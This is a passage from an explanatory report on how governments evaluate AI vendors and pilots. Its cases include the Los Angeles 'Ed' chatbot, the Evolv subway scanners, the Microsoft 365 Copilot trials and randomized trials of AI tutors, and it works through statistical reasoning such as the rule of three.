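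Vendors also treat the form as advertising, since the registry may be the first place a customer sees their product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs", and several answered the question about performance with figures on time saved. Some buyers encourage this. A city finance specialist said they didn't care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem. A vendor that honestly reports a 12% error rate may look worse in the registry than a rival that claims "high accuracy", although the buyer knows far more about the honest vendor's product. False claims can lead to legal action, such as the US government's against Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, but that comes after customers have relied on the claims.

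Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works better as the start of a conversation than as a test. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official can't verify that claim, but can ask who the reviewers are, how many cases they see an hour and how often they overrule the system. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but useful answers because it didn't expect the city to use them against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the form alone, and suggest adding independent audits, trials in a closed environment and tests that governments run themselves.

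This argument is convincing for a city with a privacy specialist, but a small town may have nobody to hold the conversation, and residents can read only the vague public answers. Narrower compulsory questions might do better. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of hiring tools to use set measures, though the researchers leave open whether such rules get more information from vendors. A buyer can also refuse a vendor that gives an empty answer, as one city's head of IT did when a vendor called its performance data proprietary.

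### Demonstrations

In a demonstration the vendor's staff run the product for the buyer, usually on examples they have prepared. Officials can confirm that the product exists, that it does the basic task and that their own clerks could use it. They learn very little about how often it goes wrong. Suppose a benefits chatbot answers 20 questions in a row correctly. Even if officials had picked those questions at random from real enquiries, a chatbot with an error rate *e* would manage this with probability

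(1 − *e*)^20,

which is still 5% when *e* is about 14%. A flawless demonstration is therefore compatible with a chatbot that gets one answer in seven wrong. If the vendor picked the questions, the demonstration says nothing useful about the error rate.

Staff can also hide faults. ProPublica reports that US prosecutors have accused a former employee of Accenture, a consulting firm, of telling others to conceal the "true state of the system" while demonstrating a cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government.

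A buyer learns more from a demonstration if it brings its own cases, such as old benefit claims with known outcomes. OMB's memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test products before they award a contract, and tells agencies running independent evaluations to keep the test data from the vendor. Managers of Maven, a US military program that looks for possible targets in images, went further and tried several vendors' products under small contracts before a larger purchase. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the Maven trials in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

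### Security certificates and who pays for them

For a security certificate, an outside assessor reads the vendor's policies, tests some of its controls and reports whether they meet a standard such as SOC 2 or one of the ISO standards. This can catch poor password control or unpatched servers, which a city's IT staff could seldom find from outside. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often use these certificates as a rough sign of a well-run company, and that nothing comparable exists for a model's behaviour or bias. A chatbot on a secure server can still give wrong advice about benefits. The security form that DeepMind completed for the Royal Free similarly didn't cover whether the company should have had the records.

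The assessor also needs to be independent. The US government reviews cloud services through the FedRAMP program so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Firms accredited by FedRAMP do much of the assessment, but the vendor chooses and pays the firm that assesses it. ProPublica has reported that the Defense Department relies on the same kind of firm.

ProPublica followed one product through this process, a Microsoft package of email and office services called GCC High, which agencies use for sensitive data. Microsoft had hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer said both firms privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence because it knew they might not want to put them in a report for a paying client. Kratos disputes this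 account, stands by its assessment and says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft says it was not aware of any private channel and always answered requests.

An assessment can be useful even if the vendor pays for it. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and the agency that houses FedRAMP says there is no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet its standards. FedRAMP can also discipline assessors, and it put Kratos on a corrective plan. But FedRAMP's need for a private channel suggests that assessors did not feel free to write everything in their reports. One remedy would be for the government to choose the firm while the vendor still pays.

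FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High largely because so many agencies already depended on it, which should worry anyone running a pilot. Agencies could use the product while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, and the Justice Department deployed it in 2020 after its own evaluation. FedRAMP staff spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but ended the talks in October 2023 because they still couldn't see how the company encrypted data as it moved between servers. A new team took over in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized the product anyway that December, with conditions and a list of its deficiencies. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions.

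A popular free chatbot could put an agency's own reviewers in the same position within months. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) draws a similar warning for AI from ProPublica's reporting on cloud services. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees, and its parent agency says the program's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves.

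### The "Ed" chatbot in Los Angeles

On 20 March 2024 Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent of the Los Angeles school district, introduced an AI chatbot called Ed at a celebration attended by California's governor and the city's mayor. Ed, which appeared as a smiling animated sun, was supposed to be a personal assistant that could, for example, tell parents their child's maths grade or direct a student to mental health support. Carvalho said that 55,000 students in 101 schools could use it immediately as a pilot. He also announced, before the pilot had produced any results, that the whole district would have it by the autumn.

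That spring Carvalho and Joanna Smith-Griffin, founder of the vendor AllHere, promoted Ed at education technology conferences. "He's going to fall in love with you," Carvalho told one audience, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026). The school board had approved the $6.2 million contract in 2023 for up to five years. The district had paid about $3 million of it when AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave, roughly three months after Ed's launch. The district then switched Ed off.

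The pilot had also been much smaller than announced. Testing later shrank to samples of students and parents in a few schools, and in July 2024 reporters struggled to find anyone who had used any part of the system. AllHere was bankrupt by September. In November federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, accusing her of defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. She pleaded not guilty. As of March 2026, the case had shown no activity since September 2025, when the court postponed a hearing to give the two sides more time to reach a resolution.

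Meanwhile Chris Whiteley, AllHere's senior director of software engineering until the company laid him off in April 2024, was warning the district about its students' data. He said that whenever a student messaged Ed, even just to say "Hello", the software pulled in all the personal information the district held on that student and their family (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Each unnecessary copy of that information is another chance for a leak. Whiteley thought the flaws could be fixed, although starting again might have been more efficient.

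Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the district's inspector general had opened an inquiry and interviewed Whiteley. Carvalho also promised a task force of outside experts and expected it to finish in about three months. About 19 months later the task force had published nothing, Keierleber and Moore found, and the inspector general's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 did not mention AllHere. No public finding has therefore confirmed or refuted Whiteley's claims about the data.

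### Which checks would have caught AllHere's problems

A reference check draws on the experience of earlier customers, usually ones the vendor has chosen. Prosecutors say Smith-Griffin falsely told investors that New York City's schools were a customer, according to The New York Times' *Start-Up Founder Who Sold A.I. Chatbot to Schools Is Charged With Fraud*. A reference call to New York would have caught this alleged lie, although it isn't public whether she told Los Angeles the same thing.

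A call to Miami-Dade, the Florida school district that Carvalho used to run, would have been more instructive. It was a real customer, which had agreed in October 2022 to pay AllHere $1.89 million for a service that texted struggling students. Even a glowing reference from Miami would have been little evidence that AllHere could build a chatbot on the records of the country's second-largest school district. But if officials had asked exactly what the company had built, they would have learned how little experience it had with AI. Experts told Education Week (2024) that Los Angeles had picked an inexperienced vendor, set too ambitious a timetable and never tightly defined the problem it wanted Ed to solve.

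Another weakness of references is that the customer may not have measured anything. Palantir told the Chicago police about "proven outcomes" in New Orleans that a later evaluation could not confirm. Customers that find faults often don't record them. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped work on a system that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the cost. GAO found that the officials kept no record of the lessons, although the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention. Emergency officials noticed that a tool for assessing disaster damage in aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. GAO recommended that four agencies start collecting such lessons, and all four agreed.

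In a financial check, the buyer looks at accounts, cash and debts to see whether the vendor will stay in business through the contract. This can show that an honest company is running out of money. Fraud is harder to catch, because the vendor supplies the papers. Prosecutors say that Smith-Griffin misled investors about revenue. They also allege that she faked emails from a financial consultant (Fittes, 2024, *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*). Investors with nearly $10 million at stake apparently believed her, so a school district reading the same papers would probably have believed her too. Confirmation straight from a bank or an independent auditor would have been harder to fake.

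A buyer that can't rule out a vendor's collapse can at least limit the cost by paying only for finished work and securing the right to keep the software. Los Angeles had paid AllHere $3 million, about half the contract, and the Los Angeles Times (2026) describes the money as payment for services that the company provided. Keierleber and Moore had trouble confirming this because the district had been slow to release the invoices.

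The paper checks would all have missed what Whiteley described. According to LAist, a local news site, district rules barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without permission, so a lawyer reading the data terms might have been satisfied. In a demonstration, Ed's reply to "Hello" would have looked the same however much data the software had fetched to produce it. An engineer could have found the problem, if it existed, in an afternoon by typing a greeting and recording the software's requests to the district's databases.

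All six checks examine the vendor, but the school board's later accusations concerned its own superintendent, Carvalho. In January 2023, five months before the board voted on the contract, an AllHere consultant who was a close friend of Carvalho invited district staff and Smith-Griffin to a meeting. Carvalho has said he had no role in choosing AllHere and that it won through legally required bidding. The FBI searched his home and office in February 2026, and he resigned that June.

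According to LAist's *Newly-released letters show L.A. school board moved to fire Alberto Carvalho* (2026), the board had accused Carvalho of accepting $4,633.37 in travel and lodging from AllHere and of attending dinners while the district was choosing a vendor. His lawyers called the board's letter a "political hit job" and said that earlier inquiries into AllHere had cleared him of misconduct. Federal authorities have not publicly connected their investigation to AllHere. The usual protection against conflicts of interest is a disclosure form that officials and consultants complete before the vote and that someone other than their boss reads.

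### What a contract lets the buyer see and change

By reviewing a contract, a lawyer can find out whether the buyer has the right to test the system, take its data back, share the results and leave, but not whether the vendor will do what it promised. The review is of little use if nobody can change the text. Federal emergency officials who wanted AI to help draft disaster plans used an existing contract to save time, and then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award. Their colleagues with the damage-assessment tool could not share its results with state partners because they had not obtained the data rights at the start. Both examples come from GAO, and officials have since retired both systems.

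Missing contract rights can also make unfairness hard to fix. Many colleges use early warning software that predicts which students will drop out, so that advisers can contact them. Vendors supply most of this software, and a typical contract lets the college see the predictions but not inspect or change the model. If the model predicts less well for some groups of students, the college can only adjust the predictions afterwards.

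In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how well such adjustments work. They used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario and a research version of an early warning system. To imitate the limits of a vendor's contract, they did not open, modify or retrain the model. They applied six correction methods. Five worked from the predicted probabilities and the students' demographic groups, and the sixth also involved training a substitute model on the college's own data. They compared the results on three standard measures of fairness and traced which students moved on and off the advisers' lists.

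The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. As the researchers set them up, two of the methods used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged, so they favoured groups that were already doing better. Small marginalized groups remained poorly served. Without accusing anyone of deception, the researchers call the outcome "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors students experience persist or get worse.

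Suppose a college has two groups of 1,000 students. Without help, 400 students in the first group and 200 in the second will drop out. Advisers can see 600 students, so a perfect model would flag exactly those who will drop out. Suppose the college instead flags 300 from each group to show equal rates on its dashboard. The dashboard looks fair, but 100 students in the first group who need help get no call, and advisers use 100 appointments on students in the second group who would have stayed anyway.

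The study covers one college and simulated restrictions, so its results may not hold for every commercial product. Access to the model would not solve every problem. Mathematicians have proved that when groups drop out at different rates, no method can satisfy all the common fairness measures at once, and researchers with full access have run into the same trade-offs. But a college with better contract terms could at least find out which data the vendor used and which outcome counts as success in the model, and ask for changes to either. It has the most power to demand those terms before it signs.

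### Who can judge the evidence

Public bodies are short of people who can understand vendors' answers, certificates and test results. For its 2026 report, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, reviewed 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. Officials at all five said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying AI to help assess benefit claims struggled to write criteria for choosing between vendors. At Homeland Security, a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts delayed the purchase of a tool for detecting network threats.

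The 13 cases are not a representative sample, and the evidence of a shortage comes mostly from officials describing their own teams. But GAO chose some of these agencies because their AI buying was relatively mature, so a typical town probably has a worse shortage. Kuehnert and colleagues had reviewers trained in evaluating AI score the FactSheets because they doubted that ordinary purchasing staff could judge the claims.

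Experts matter most when the vendor, rather than the agency, initiates the use of AI. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot it had not requested. GAO notes that agencies can get new features quickly this way, but may face unexpected costs and declining accuracy if the contract has no terms on AI. Without a written requirement, officials also have nothing to compare the vendor's answers with. Tests during the pilot can fill some of these gaps if someone at the agency knows how to design them.

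| Check | Who produces the evidence | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor | A product designed for a different use; a vendor that won't answer | False or untested claims; faults the vendor doesn't know about |
| Demonstration | The vendor's staff, usually with their own examples | A product that doesn't exist or can't do the basic task | The error rate on the buyer's cases; unnecessary use of personal data |
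| Security certificate | An assessor, usually one the vendor pays | Weak security practices | Wrong or biased answers; anything the vendor keeps from the assessor |
| References | Earlier customers, usually ones the vendor picks | Invented customers; poor support; lack of relevant experience | Faults that customers never measured or wrote down |
| Financial check | The vendor, unless the buyer goes to its bank or auditor | A company that is running out of money | Forged accounts |
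| Contract review | Lawyers for the vendor or the buyer | Missing rights to test, to control data or to leave | Promises the vendor doesn't keep |

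## What the results of a pilot can prove

A pilot lets officials watch a system handle their own cases, which a questionnaire or certificate can't do. The results can still mislead them, usually in one of four ways. If nobody measured a comparison group, officials can't tell what would have happened without the system. If the trial was small, it probably missed any harm that affects one person in ten thousand. The sites and users who agree to go first are often the ones most likely to do well. And if the vendor measures the results or decides which ones to publish, the system may look better than it is.

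The housing office's letter-sorting program could suffer from all four. Suppose the office announces after three months that tenants now wait 9 days for a repair, down from 12. Waits may fall every spring, when fewer pipes burst. If nobody wrote in about a gas leak, the office doesn't know whether the program would mark such a letter as urgent. The district's manager may have volunteered because her staff were keen and had little backlog. The 9-day figure may come from the vendor's dashboard, which counts from when the program opens a letter, not from when the letter arrives. The office could therefore be wrong about the program's effect even if it published the figure in good faith.

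### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a trial of Evolv's weapons scanners at a press conference in a subway station in March 2024. Riders walk through a scanner that resembles a metal detector and is supposed to use sensors and software to tell weapons from other items. Adams expected that "every turnstile" would eventually be able to identify a gun, CBS News reported. The police paid nothing for the trial, which began in late July and ran for 30 days at 20 stations. In late August Adams called the trial "very impressive", according to ArcaMax. The police published no figures until October, after repeated requests from City & State for its article *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024).

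The police then released a four-sentence statement, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Officers had carried out 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. ABC News says only that millions of people ride the subway each day, so the last column below assumes three million.

| | 30-day pilot | Average day of the pilot | Day with 3 million riders scanned |
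|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 | About 92 | 3,000,000 |
| False alarms | 118 | About 4 | About 129,000 |
| Knives found | 12 | Fewer than 1 | About 13,000 |
| All alarms | 130 | About 4 | About 142,000 |
| Guns found | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

The police put the false alarm rate at 4.29%, which is 118 divided by 2,749. The share of alarms that were real matters more to the officers who have to respond. If each knife set off one alarm, 12 of the 130 alarms were real, or about 9%. That share may be even lower, because the police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were tools that riders may carry, such as pocket knives.

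Four false alarms a day are a nuisance, but clearing 129,000 would take 8,600 officer-hours a day, or more than a thousand eight-hour shifts, if each one occupied two officers for two minutes. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the police did not say how long each screening took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused. The false alarm rate might also change in a rush-hour crowd. City & State (2024) had reported earlier that month that Evolv's own chief executive had warned against using the scanners in subways.

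The Legal Aid Society, which opposed the scanners, called the pilot "objectively a failure". The false alarms support that verdict better than the absence of guns does, because the scanners may have found no guns either because nobody carried one or because they missed them. To measure missed guns, officers would have had to search riders who set off no alarm, and nothing in the published figures suggests that they did.

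There were probably very few guns to find. If one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, the chance that 2,749 riders include no gun is

(1 − 1/10,000)^2,749,

or about 76%. The same assumption shows how little each alarm would mean. Among a million riders, 100 would be carrying a gun. Even if the scanners caught all 100, they would also raise about 43,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 430 would lead officers to a gun.

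The police could have cheaply measured how often the scanners missed guns by sending plain-clothes officers through with unloaded guns in bags, coats and holsters, and counting how many set off the alarm. The city also hoped the scanners would deter people from carrying guns, which is harder to test because people who leave their guns at home never appear in the figures. The city would have had to compare stations with and without scanners, and violent crime in the subway is rare enough that 20 stations over 30 days would have shown little either way. The police had not signed a contract with Evolv by October.

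### What a clean record proves

Officials often report that nothing went wrong in a pilot. How much comfort they can take from this depends on the number of cases, as it does with a vendor's flawless demonstration. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

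(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a pilot has no failures in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 1 in 20.

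A benefits chatbot that gives 300 correct answers in a row could still be wrong up to 1% of the time. If a million people then use it once each, as many as 10,000 could get a wrong answer. The true number may be far lower, but the pilot can't rule out 10,000.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
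| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The rule assumes that the cases are independent, and in pilots they often aren't. Suppose ten clerks each ask the chatbot 30 questions about their own speciality. If the chatbot either knows a speciality or doesn't, the agency has in effect tested only ten cases, and the upper bound is about 26% (by the exact formula, because the shortcut is too rough for so few cases). The rule also assumes that somebody checks every answer, since a wrong answer that nobody notices counts as a success.

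For the subway trial, the rule gives 3/2,749, so fewer than about one in 900 scans at those stations would find a gun. This result puts no limit on how many guns the scanners miss.

Few pilots can reach 30,000 live cases, but an agency can also look for rare failures by running the chatbot on tens of thousands of old claims. It can test the chatbot with deliberately difficult questions too, as the police could have tested with unloaded guns. The failure rate on these questions will be higher than in daily use, so officials shouldn't report it as the everyday rate. But a question about an unusual visa or a recent bereavement may reveal a fault that 300 ordinary enquiries would miss.

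### Minutes saved with Microsoft 365 Copilot

The lack of a comparison group matters most for office software, where the question is more about benefit than harm. In 2025 the British government published two evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Both covered the same three months at the end of 2024.

The larger trial gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organizations. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) used figures from Microsoft's own usage dashboard and a survey of users towards the end of the trial. The 7,115 respondents estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from bands that ran from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Officials took the middle of each band, but counted the top one as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes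 a day, or 13 working days a year.

Fewer than four in ten licence holders answered, and those who did seem to have been the keener users. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while the dashboard showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If that 20% saved no time, the average saving per licence falls to about 21 minutes. Officials also couldn't find out what people did with the time they saved.

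Those doubts were less visible in the publicity. Microsoft wrote that Copilot "saved users an average of 26 minutes per day", without mentioning that this was the users' own estimate. The government's executive summary had used almost the same words. Microsoft hosted a webinar with the Government Digital Service to present the findings, advertised on its page *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*.

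The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, also ran its own study with 1,000 licences. About 70% went to volunteers and 30% to staff chosen at random. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), analysed 300 diaries in which staff recorded each task they did with Copilot during one week, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Unlike the larger trial, the report counted time as lost if someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot.

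The correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and on presentations from 0.8 hours to nothing. Generating images went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour, since much of it was work nobody needed. Drafting documents still saved 1.3 hours per task, the most of the four.

Even after the correction, the diaries roughly agree with the larger trial. The adjusted savings across all recorded tasks total about two hours per person for the week, or 24 minutes a day. So civil servants estimate their time savings fairly consistently, but people can be consistently wrong about how long a task would have taken without help.

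The evaluators therefore watched six staff with Copilot and five without it do short tasks. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot scored the results for accuracy out of 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
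| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users were much faster and more accurate at summaries, but slower and less accurate at data analysis, where the diaries had reported a time saving. With eleven people, one unusually good spreadsheet user could account for the difference, and the department treats this test only as a supplement to the diaries. But it was the only part of either study in which someone other than the user measured the time taken.

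The department found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation, so the evaluators collected little data on it, and these findings aren't evidence that Copilot failed to raise it.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues who had no licence, adjusting for differences such as grade, job and enthusiasm for AI. The estimated saving was 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks, about a quarter less than the cross-government figure. The gap can't be attributed to the comparison group alone, because the staff and the questions also differed. The department acknowledges that uncertainty remains because managers and peers influenced who got a licence, nobody measured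 working time before the trial, and all the outcomes were self-reported.

Better evidence would have taken little extra work. The Department for Work and Pensions gave out licences on a first-come, first-served basis, but it could have drawn lots among the people who wanted one and compared those who got a licence with those who didn't. The Department for Business and Trade had already picked about 300 licence holders at random, and a second random sample of staff without licences would have turned that part of the pilot into a randomized trial.

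### Sites that go first

A trial with a sound comparison group gives a reliable answer for the place where it happened, but that answer may not hold elsewhere. The best evidence on this comes from *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015), which studied a programme by the company Opower that posted reports to American households comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. Electric utilities ran 111 trials covering 8.6 million households. Each trial chose at random who received the reports, so its result was reliable for its own customers.

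Households cut their electricity use by about 1.7% in the first ten trials and by an average of 1.26% in the next 101. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the later results, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating, but the predictions were still a third to a half too high. Nationwide, that error would amount to $560 million to $920 million worth of electricity in the first year.

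Utilities in areas with richer and more environmentally minded residents adopted the programme sooner, and those residents responded more to it. Utilities also tended to start with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, before extending the programme to others. An earlier study of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb found effects three to six times larger than those in the first ten trials.

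Starting a program with the customers who will benefit most is an honest and sensible use of money. It becomes a problem only when somebody uses the early results to forecast the later ones. A similar problem arose in medicine after two large trials of an operation to clear a neck artery. Surgeons nearly doubled their use of the operation, but the trials had admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Patients at other hospitals died more often, and drugs might have been the better choice for some of them.

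An AI vendor looking for a reference customer has the same reasons to start with a capable, willing site, and there may be only one such site instead of ten. The product may then fail at the next site. In San Antonio, Texas, classification algorithms that vendors had trained on closed campuses in distant Midwestern cities often failed in the field, according to *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025). Royall led the city team that tested new technology for seven years. The team ran nearly 30 pilots with fixed end dates, on products that included AI cameras, chatbots for residents and generative AI for procurement, and reported the evidence to the city's leaders.

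That is plausible, since a camera on a closed campus probably films the same few roads and vehicles every day, while a city has roadworks, street vendors and glare. But Royall doesn't name the products or give failure rates, and is arguing for shared performance benchmarks, so this is an experienced official's testimony more than a measurement. The account also shows a limit to what one city can do with good evidence, because San Antonio was too small a customer to make vendors meet the requirements for new purchases that the team based on its findings.

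### Two trials of AI tutors

Unlike the Copilot evaluations, two studies published in 2026 assigned an AI tool at random. Both tested AI mathematics tutors in ordinary schools. Google DeepMind led the study of its own tutor, and independent researchers ran the other.

The Google trial included 1,763 pupils in 12 government-supported schools in one district of Sierra Leone. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned half of 48 classrooms to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher planned and led each lesson. The other classrooms had their usual lessons.

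Pupils in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread.) The 95% interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Pupils already good at maths gained the most.

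*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. Grades were chosen at random within each school, and struggling pupils in those grades spent their daily remedial maths session on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, available. Pupils in the other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in 14 of the schools already included some other maths software. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move a middle-ranked pupil up about three places in a hundred.

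That gain was close to what earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor would predict. Low use of the tutor may be one reason. Although 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and asked for help in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. A vendor's dashboard could truthfully have reported the 96% figure without showing how rarely pupils used the tutor.

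| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Who led it | Google DeepMind, with the non-profit Fab AI leading the evaluation | Researchers at a university and a consulting firm |
| Who paid | Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation | A US foundation, two Canadian research councils and a poverty research centre |
| Who made the tests | Oxford MeasurEd, a consultancy hired for the trial | The company behind the district's regular tests |
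| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years |
| Extra support | A monitor stationed at every school | Existing staff |
| Gain | 0.258 standard deviations | 0.06 to 0.08 per school year |

The two numbers in the table aren't comparable, so they don't show that vendors exaggerate. The studies differed in country, pupils, tests and the alternatives to the tutor. Teachers in Sierra Leone built lessons around the tutor, while pupils in Tennessee had to decide to ask it for help. Any of these differences could explain a gap of this size.

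The Sierra Leone team also protected its result against the vendor's interest. The researchers published their plan before the trial, so they couldn't choose a flattering measure afterwards. Oxford MeasurEd wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The registered plan, *Evaluating the impact of Gemini Guided Learning on mathematics achievement* (Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar), lists Fab AI as the evaluator and Google DeepMind as a collaborator, but a team led by a Google researcher wrote the final report.

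Google's involvement matters more for its effect on what the trial tested. Each school had devices, a day of teacher training and a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed faults. The comparison classrooms had neither the tablets nor the paired work, so the trial measured the effect of the whole package. This is close to the report's own point that the intervention was no "technological fix". A ministry that can't afford a monitor in every school would be buying a version that nobody has yet tested. The Tennessee result is probably a better guide to what a district gets when it buys only the software.

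Vendors also choose how to describe a result. The Sierra Leone report is cautious, but Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* presents two studies, including the Sierra Leone one, as showing a "positive profound effect". The report is the first in a series, and Google says it will publish the trials one by one, so outsiders can check the public registry for any that never appear.

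Khan Academy, the vendor in Tennessee, had no control over the study, but its founder, Sal Khan, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that 0.14 standard deviations was the number to "anchor on". This is the researchers' estimate of the effect of a full year of participation in the second year, and Khan also reports the lower figures. There is a fair argument for using it, since about two in five pupils had left the remedial classes by the end and so were no longer using the program.

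But Khan describes the 0.14 as a comparison of pupils who stayed in the classes all year. The researchers deliberately avoided that comparison because pupils leave when their scores improve, so it would drop the pupils the program had helped most. They kept everyone in the comparison and scaled up the result to allow for those who had left. The lower figure is more useful to a district deciding whether to pay, because some of its pupils will leave the classes too.

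### A pilot whose result could change a decision

A threshold written down beforehand would have changed the subway trial. Suppose the police had announced in March that they would drop the scanners if false alarms exceeded 1% of scans or if more than two of 100 staged guns got through. With a false alarm rate of 4.29%, they would have had to drop the scanners in August, and it would have been hard to call the results "very impressive." The tutoring researchers showed how to make such a commitment credible by publicly registering their plans before they had results.

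The threshold should reflect what the buyer needs, which also determines the size of the trial. For a benefit, a common rule of thumb gives the number of people in each group as

16/*d*²,

where *d* is the smallest worthwhile effect in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of 0.25, like the one in Sierra Leone, needs about 260 pupils per group. An effect of 0.07, like the one in Tennessee, needs about 3,300. Researchers need more if they assign whole classes, since classmates resemble one another, and fewer if they have earlier test scores. For a harm, the rule of three gives the number of clean cases. If no affordable trial is large enough, the agency should say so and plan to keep measuring after launch.

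Most pilots can have a fair comparison group because they start with too few licences for every office. If an agency has 20 offices and licences for ten, it can choose the ten by lottery and promise the others the system later if it works. The lottery should include offices with old records, poor connections or many callers who don't speak the main language, and the vendor should give the chosen offices only the support it would provide under the full contract. If the system needs a vendor's engineer in every office, the agency should count the cost of those engineers when it decides whether to buy.

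Someone other than the vendor should measure the outcome, ideally from records the office already keeps, such as the date of a repair or a successful appeal. The agency needs the raw logs as well as the dashboard, and a publication date that applies whatever the result. In New York, the public waited two months for a four-sentence statement that left out the facts needed to estimate the cost.

Testing whether a tool works doesn't have to take years. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a quick randomized trial of Medly, an AI tutor for pupils in England preparing for their science GCSEs. Pupils with access to it scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than those who revised as usual. Because many pupils dropped out, the follow-up was short and the test matched the curriculum closely, the paper calls the result a "provisional causal signal" and treats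 these weaknesses as things for the next trial to check. A result like this could reasonably persuade a school system to pay for a larger trial, but not yet for a national licence.

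## Monitoring and ending a pilot that the public uses

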